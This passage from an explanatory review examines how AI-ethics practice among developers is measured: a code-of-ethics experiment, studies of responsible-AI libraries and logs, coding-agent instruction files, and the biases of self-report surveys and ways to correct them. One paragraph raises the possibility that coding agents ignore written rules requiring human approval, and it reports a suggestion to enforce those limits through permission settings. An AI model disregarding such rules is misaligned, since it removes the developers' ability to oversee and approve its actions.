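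The researchers tracked reading among the students but had no record of how carefully the professionals read the code. When they repeated the analysis with only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's description, they still found no significant difference. Thirty seconds is enough to skim a page but not to work out how a principle applies to one's own job.

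The experiment is therefore evidence against expecting much from a code of ethics that new employees read once and put away, which is probably how many people encounter their company's principles. It doesn't show that codes are useless, and Murphy-Hill told NC State's news service (2018) that maintaining an up-to-date code was still "an admirable thing for ACM to do".

Longer exposure might not help if the code is as vague as the general guidelines and checklists that practitioners complain about. In an article summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gogoll and colleagues argue that codes of conduct can barely guide ethical decisions in software development. This experiment did not compare a general code with one that gives specific instructions, which would be necessary to test this.

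News stories may be more effective than codes of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that discusses software engineering research, recommends using such stories as lessons. The idea is worth trying, but the researchers didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have been more careful. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the study can't show whether knowing about it influences professionals.

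Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment since 2018. A new version could use dilemmas about AI, such as whether to release the hiring tool, and compare one reading with several weeks of training and discussion. It would still measure what people say they would do, but the researchers could then check whether trained participants raised more problems in their own projects.

### What developers say and what their code contains

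Project records show what developers have done, without relying on their memory or self-assessment. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 public machine-learning projects on GitHub that used at least one of 20 responsible-AI libraries, such as Fairlearn or SHAP. They counted the places where the code called a library function.

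They also emailed 2,735 contributors to these projects between February and April 2024 and received 22 replies (0.8%). One question was which principles people most commonly implemented.

| Principle | Projects using a library for it (of 85) | Function calls | Survey answers naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 47 | 439 | 2 |
| Privacy | 26 | 5,120 | 3 |
| Fairness | 14 | 118 | 4 |
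| Security and safety | 3 | 55 | 9 |

The survey ranks the four principles in exactly the reverse order of their project counts. Foalem and colleagues infer that practitioners value some principles that they don't implement. The comparison is weak evidence for this, though it may be true, because the paper doesn't match the 22 respondents to their projects, and 13 of them were researchers. The respondents may also have understood "security" more broadly than Foalem and colleagues did. A developer who controls access to applicants' data and fixes vulnerabilities can truthfully say they implement security without using either of the two libraries in that category, which are both for working with protected data.

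The project counts also depend on the list of libraries. Ten of the 20 libraries were for transparency and explainability, so these unsurprisingly came first, and none was specifically for accountability. The choice of projects also means the study can't show how many machine-learning projects use responsible AI libraries.

The number of library calls is a poor measure of effort. Privacy libraries account for 89% of calls, an average of about 197 for each project that used one, compared with eight for fairness libraries. But a team building a hiring tool might need only one call to test selection rates before every release, while another team might call a fairness library 50 times in an experiment it later abandons. The counts also exclude teams that write their own tests or use a spreadsheet.

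Privacy also looks less prominent in developers' discussions. The researchers read a random sample of 382 issue reports, in which people raise bugs and suggestions, from machine-learning projects. Only 31 concerned any of the four principles, and five of those concerned privacy. Developers may have had little to discuss because they had found privacy techniques that worked, or because few of these projects handled personal data.

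Some of the survey answers don't fit easily with a simple link between knowledge and practice. Four of the 22 contributors said they weren't familiar with responsible AI principles at all, even though their projects used these libraries. They may have worked on unrelated parts of the code, or used a tool like SHAP just to find out why a model performed badly, without thinking of this as responsible AI. Code can show that someone used a tool, but it rarely shows why, or whether they interpreted the results correctly (the toolkit studies in the previous section found plenty of misuse).

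### Logs that leave out fairness

The study's comparison of opinions with logs is more convincing. A log is a record that a program writes as it runs, which an auditor can later use to reconstruct what happened. The researchers classified a sample of 340 instructions to write to a log:

- 249 recorded no measurement of the model, only general information such as messages for finding bugs.
- 48 recorded settings used to train the model.
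- 17 recorded its performance, such as its accuracy.
- 15 recorded model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.
- 11 were unclear.

The logs contained no measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. Yet 21 of the 22 survey respondents agreed that logging for fairness was vital for auditing responsible AI. When the researchers asked which measures they considered, documented or logged in practice, 20 chose performance measures such as accuracy, and nobody chose individual fairness, which concerns whether a model treats similar people alike. These answers about specific measures were much closer to what the logs contained than the answers to the broad question were.

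This suggests practitioners can report their own omissions quite accurately if the question is specific enough. One wrote that their logging supported responsible AI "in no way, because the top-down commitment is missing". Another said they logged information to compare models for class bias or imbalance, so some logging for responsible AI does happen.

Logs are an incomplete record too. One credit risk project calculated fairness measures but saved them in a separate file, so an auditor who looked only at its logs could wrongly conclude that the team had never tested for fairness.

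### Instructions for coding agents

Since these surveys, many developers have begun to use AI agents to write code, and the instructions they give the agents are a new kind of project record. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 public projects, most of them collected in August 2026. It used two language models to look for statements matching any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, the list Pant and colleagues used in their 2022–23 survey. Such statements appeared in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of projects. People checked samples of the classifications and found some files wrongly flagged and others missed, errors that would largely cancel out in the share of files.

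These percentages are much higher than the 8% of issue reports that concerned responsible AI, but they come from files that set out how an agent should behave while it writes software, and that software may not use AI at all. Gao and colleagues also counted statements that matched a principle even if the developer had only wanted good engineering. Accountability mostly appeared as a requirement for a person to approve the agent's actions, and transparency as an instruction to explain its work and report it honestly. The statements mainly concerned developers and others involved in the project, and rarely society or the environment.

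In the study, fairness mostly meant accessibility and translating or adapting software for different places. That fits Australia's definition of fairness but has little to do with selection rates. If the makers of a hiring tool told their agent to make the application form work with screen readers, this would count as fairness in the study even if nobody had checked how the tool ranked disabled applicants.

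The files are good evidence of what developers asked for, but the study didn't test whether agents follow those instructions. The researchers suggest using permission settings to enforce specific limits, so that an agent can't act without human approval even if it ignores a written rule requiring it.

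## Sources of error in self-reported answers

Code, logs and quizzes can measure only part of what the surveys cover. For example, a code repository won't show that an engineer believes delaying a release would hurt their career, so researchers still have to ask. The answers can be wrong for several reasons, not all of which make practitioners or their employers look better than they are.

### Wanting to look good

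Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's employer look good. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) traces it to fear of material consequences such as losing a job, concern about what other people will think, and the wish to think well of oneself. An engineer who released a hiring tool without testing its selection rates could have all three motives. Anonymity does little to protect self-image, because respondents still know what they answered.

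The bias usually raises ratings, but estimates of its size vary widely. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a study of Ugandan firms in which 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, compared direct questions with an indirect method in 264 experiments and found that the bias was typically under 10 percentage points. These results are compatible. For example, if one firm in ten evades tax and 85% of evaders deny it, a survey understates evasion by only 8.5 points. The indirect method can't correct for people's wish to think well of themselves, so the true bias may be somewhat larger than Blair and colleagues estimate.

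Bursztyn and colleagues argue that people distort an answer only if they think someone might learn it, believe they know which answer that person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An employer's own staff survey is therefore more prone to distorted answers than an anonymous university survey like the Swedish one. Even in an anonymous survey, respondents may not feel safe. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. Practitioner surveys often ask for job, country and company size, so the only AI ethicist at a small firm might reasonably hold back.

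### Who answers, and how many

Self-selection probably makes practitioners look more familiar with AI ethics than they are, because interested people are more likely to respond. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 practitioners, half of whom are interested in AI ethics. Of the interested half, 80% are familiar with accountability as a principle, compared with 40% of the others, so the true share is 60%. If 10% of the interested people reply but only 2% of the others do, the researchers get 60 answers, 44 of them (73%) from people familiar with the principle. Inviting 100,000 people would produce 6,000 answers, but the share would still be 73%.

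The effect on ratings of employers is harder to predict, because people who care about ethics may judge their company more harshly or may have chosen one that shares their concern.

Even when the invitation is neutral, like the Maine team's, respondents learn a survey's subject once they start and can then drop out. Baldwin and colleagues report that 120 of the 450 people they recruited through Prolific didn't finish. If people who found the subject dull were more likely to quit, the final sample was still partly self-selected.

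Chance adds a further error, which does shrink as the sample grows. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

About 95% of random samples give a result within the margin of error of the true share. For a share of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/51), or about 14 percentage points, with 51 people, about 10 points with 100, and about 5 points with 414. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Comparing two surveys combines their margins, so a 51-person survey and a 414-person survey could differ by up to about 15 points through chance alone.

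These margins of error hold only for random samples, and none of the practitioner surveys used one. The 14-point margin for the Swedish survey is best treated as a rough minimum, because self-selection and mistaken answers add an unknown amount of error.

### Habits of ticking boxes

Some people choose the middle of a scale because they don't know the answer or would rather not judge. This brings the average ratings of good and bad companies closer together. Suppose informed employees would rate one company 4.5 on average and another 1.5 on a five-point scale. If 30% of staff at both tick 3 instead, the averages become 4.05 and 1.95, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.1. A "don't know" option would help, though some people will still tick 3 rather than admit they don't know.

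Some people tend to agree with statements or choose the ends of a scale regardless of the question. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) mention both habits in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* as reasons why two people's answers may not be comparable. Habitual agreement inflates the results when the statements are favourable, such as "I have a good understanding of AI ethics". Questions that ask for a rating from "very poor" to "excellent", as the Swedish survey did, are less prone to this problem.

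Researchers can detect habitual agreement by including a few unfavourable statements, but respondents may misread them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advice, 15 of 121 participants agreed that they were never alert to privacy and security issues when using AI. Some may have agreed out of habit, while others may have overlooked the word "never".

A habit of giving high ratings can also make two otherwise unrelated ratings correlate. Suppose the habit accounts for 30% of the variation both in how familiar engineers say they are with ethical principles and in how often they say they consider them, and nothing else links the two ratings. Each rating then has a correlation of √0.30, or about 0.55, with the habit, and their correlation with each other is the product of these two correlations, 0.30. If the habit accounts for 30% of the variation in one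 rating and 10% in the other, the correlation between the ratings is about 0.17.

Some respondents tend to give high or low ratings whatever the question, which can create a false correlation between their answers. A correlation of 0.30 would be statistically significant even with 51 respondents, and a larger sample would only make the false link look more certain. This habit may account for some of the links between familiarity and practice in the Maine survey, though the figure of 0.30 is only an illustration. It is a much poorer explanation for differences between averages, and can't easily explain why the same people rated their familiarity with governance initiatives a full point lower than their familiarity with principles.

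### Different standards and missing knowledge

Two people can see the same thing and rate it differently because they disagree about what counts as good. In 2002, King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents gave themselves higher ratings, although Mexicans had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated how much say several imaginary people had, including a man who can't vote and "suffers in silence". Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale, the Mexican respondents had the higher ratings.

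Practitioners could easily use different standards when they rate their organisations' readiness for responsible AI. An engineer at a bank with regular audits may rate the bank's readiness a 3 because the auditors keep finding gaps, while an engineer at a start-up with a page of principles gives the start-up a 4. Differing standards can put groups in the wrong order, though they don't push every average in the same direction.

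These sources of error may also help explain why self-ratings are such a poor guide to tested knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies of German-speaking adults and found a correlation of only 0.055 between how well people thought they understood AI and their test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used related self-rating questionnaires, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. They also covered AI in general, not responsible AI.

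Many respondents don't know enough about their company to rate it. Blair and colleagues' theory of sensitive questions assumes that each respondent has a true answer, which they then report or distort. A tester who has never thought about whether the company is prepared for responsible AI has no such answer, but can still tick a box. They might choose the middle rating, judge the whole company by their own team, or give a good rating because they like working there. Making the survey anonymous doesn't correct these errors, because the tester isn't hiding anything. Rani and colleagues report that professionals often don't know how much decision-making power different roles have in AI development, so even people on the same project may be guessing about each other's work.

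### When self-reports are the right evidence

Researchers need self-reports to learn what people believe. If engineers think a manager would punish them for delaying a release, they will probably keep quiet about a failed test, even if the manager would have thanked them. An audit of the company's policies could easily miss this belief. The same applies to morale and to whether staff trust the ethics board enough to contact it.

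Anonymity seems to make people answer more honestly. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, people are more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when researchers promise anonymity, and online surveys are less prone to social desirability bias than interviews. In a Norwegian experiment, the rate at which people overreported voting was 4.2% by phone and 2.8% online. However, too many assurances of anonymity can backfire by making respondents wonder why the question is so sensitive.

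Answers that go against the respondent's interest deserve particular weight, because people often deny embarrassing things they have done but rarely confess to things they haven't. In the Ugandan study, only about 5% of the firms that admitted evading tax when asked directly had not evaded it. An engineer's admission that they released a model without a required test is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than a colleague's denial. A low rating of one's employer falls somewhere in between, since some respondents may give a 1 out of anger about their pay.

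### Invented principles

One way to catch people who claim too much is to ask about things that don't exist. A survey on responsible AI could ask respondents to rate their familiarity with each of these, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"):

- Accountability
- Contestability
- Inferential reciprocity
- The Tallinn Code on Model Stewardship

The last two are made up. "Inferential reciprocity" is the weaker test, because a respondent could guess a meaning and sincerely believe they knew the idea. Respondents are less likely to mistakenly recognise an invented document, but so many real ones exist that researchers would have to check for similar ones.

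In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people how familiar they were with 150 names, events, products and other items, 30 of which did not exist. In one study, 137 Canadian students claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. The researchers scored knowledge separately from the tendency to claim it. For example, someone who claims 90% of real items and 60% of invented ones can tell them apart about as well as someone who claims 40% and 10%, but is much more inclined to claim familiarity. An ordinary familiarity question, with no invented items, would make the first person look far better informed.

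In one study, students who noticed a warning that some items were invented claimed less knowledge. This suggests that some people overclaim to look good, but overclaiming can also be sincere. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, people who considered themselves experts claimed to know more invented concepts, and a warning did not weaken this link. Making people feel more expert in geography also led them to claim familiarity with places that don't exist. A short ethics course could have the same effect on engineers, so a rise in reported familiarity afterwards would be more convincing evidence of learning if claims about invented items had not risen too.

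The method is easy to use, but invented items took up a fifth of the questionnaire in these studies, and results depend on how plausible those items are. *Vocabulary overclaiming* warns that respondents can claim to know more of the invented names when the names merely sound familiar. Most of the tests asked students about general knowledge. The closest to this subject was a 1991 study, cited by Paulhus and colleagues, that used invented items to adjust for bias in self-reports of unethical behaviour.

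### Short descriptions that anchor the scale

The imaginary people in the China–Mexico study are examples of anchoring vignettes, short descriptions that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate them reveal differences in their standards. For responsible AI, researchers could first ask, "How prepared is your organisation to build AI responsibly?" and then ask the same question about three makers of hiring software:

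- Company A has published ethical principles, but nobody tests its software for fairness.
- Company B tests every release for fairness, but managers can ignore a failed test.
- Company C tests every release for fairness, and a failed test stops the release until someone fixes the problem.

Two engineers might answer like this, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Company | Lenient engineer | Strict engineer |
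|---|---|---|
| Their own | 4 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 |

Judged against the vignettes, the strict engineer's company is better prepared than the lenient engineer's, even though its rating of 3 is lower. The strict engineer places their company between Companies B and C, while the lenient engineer places theirs level with Company B.

This correction works only if respondents understand the vignettes in the same way and judge their own company by the standard they apply to the others. Loyal employees may rate their own company a point higher than they would rate Company B for the same practices, and the vignettes would not correct this bias. Each set of vignettes also covers only one aspect of preparedness, so privacy would need its own set.

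The main drawback of vignettes is that they make a survey longer. King and colleagues usually used five to seven for each self-rating. Their statistical model lets researchers show the vignettes to only part of the sample, and *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for choosing the most useful ones. Asking people to pick the vignette closest to their own situation would be quicker, but King and colleagues found that it worked less well, partly because people struggled to keep all the descriptions in mind. They had tested vignettes on subjects such as health and political freedom in 60 countries, so vignettes have been tried much more broadly than invented items.

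### Questions about particular events

Researchers can also avoid the word "prepared" and ask about a specific event, such as "When did an ethics or fairness review last change something your team was about to release?" The answers might be "in the past three months", "three to twelve months ago", "more than a year ago", "never", "we have no such reviews" and "I don't know". They could then ask what changed.

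Respondents don't need a standard for "good" to say whether a review changed a release plan, and the question has no comfortable midpoint. They can still lie or forget, but researchers can check their answers against release records. Bursztyn and colleagues describe five decades of Norwegian election surveys in which 96% of answers about voting agreed with official turnout records. Release reviews are probably harder to report accurately than voting, because an engineer may not have attended the review or may not know why a manager changed the plan.

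An accurate answer can still be a poor measure of preparedness. King and colleagues warn that very concrete questions about big concepts often produce more consistent answers without measuring the concept any better. Asked when a review last led to a change, a careful team whose reviews rarely find problems might answer "never", while a careless team might recall a review that changed the wording on a button. Asking about several kinds of event would help, such as the last time a failed test stopped a release and the last time someone outside the team examined the system.

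Checking answers against company records is harder than just collecting them, because the company has to give researchers access. It also conflicts with anonymity, since researchers need to know whose answer goes with which record. Matching answers to teams instead of individuals would be a reasonable compromise, if the teams are large enough to hide who gave each answer.

### Indirect questions

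Indirect questions let people admit something without revealing it about themselves. In a list experiment, the method Blair and colleagues studied, respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. A survey of engineers might use these four for the past year:

- I moved to a different team.
- I gave a talk outside my company.
- I used a chatbot to help write code.
- I interviewed a job candidate.

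A randomly chosen half of the respondents would see a fifth statement: "I released an AI system without a test that my company requires." If the average count is 1.8 for the four-statement list and 2.1 for the five-statement list, an estimated 30% of engineers have done this.

The method is very imprecise, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the other statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that it would take 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Applying their formula to smaller samples, with a true share of 50% and their average values for the other statements, gives the following:

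| Respondents | Margin of error for a list experiment | Bias at which it starts to beat a direct question |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 points | About 25 points |
| 100 | 36 points | About 18 points |
| 414 | 18 points | About 9 points |

Since the bias is typically under 10 points, a list experiment would rarely have improved surveys of these sizes. List experiments can also confuse respondents. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared them with records for individual respondents, and in both the direct question was more accurate. In the Ugandan study, false admissions rose from about 5% of all admissions with the direct question to 18% with the list experiment.

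The randomised response technique uses a coin toss to keep individual answers anonymous. Respondents toss the coin in private, answer truthfully if it lands heads and say "yes" if it lands tails. If 20 of 100 people say "no", they are among the roughly 50 who tossed heads, so about 30 of those 50, or 60%, have done what the question asks about. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the technique performs poorly in many settings. In one set of experiments, more than 79% of people said they had fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

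A simpler indirect method is to ask respondents about their colleagues. An engineer could answer "Of ten engineers at your company, how many would delay a release over a failed fairness test?" without admitting anything about themselves. The evidence for such questions is thin, though in one study, asking people how their friends and acquaintances would vote predicted election results better than asking about their own vote. The method works best when respondents know the group well, so it would suit a question about their own team better than one about a company of 10,000. It is probably the most practical indirect method for surveys with a few hundred respondents.

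### Several people at each company

Researchers who want to compare companies should ask more than one person at each. Suppose 30% of the variation in preparedness ratings reflects real differences between companies, and 70% comes from personal standards, moods and guesses. Averaging the ratings of five people from each company divides the personal part by five, from 70 to 14. Real differences then account for 30 parts out of 44, or 68% of the variation between the averages.

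Averaging five people's answers assumes that they make different mistakes. If they have all read the same company newsletter overstating the organisation's readiness, their average will be too high. Researchers should include people from different departments and ranks, who are less likely to share the same gaps in knowledge. They can also put different questions to different people. If engineers rate their own familiarity with the principles while their managers report how often the engineers raise ethical issues, one person's habit of giving high ratings can't create a link between the two.

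Psychologists have long checked people's descriptions of themselves against ratings from several informed observers. Paulhus and colleagues had students rate one another's personalities after seven weekly meetings in groups of four or five, and they describe collecting such evidence as complicated and time-consuming. Collecting it in companies would be harder. If five people answer at each company, a survey of 200 people covers only 40 companies, and even with a random sample, an estimated share of companies near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Employers would usually have to agree to take part, and those with something to hide might refuse. Those that agree shouldn't choose the five respondents themselves, because they would be tempted to nominate the people who run the ethics programme.
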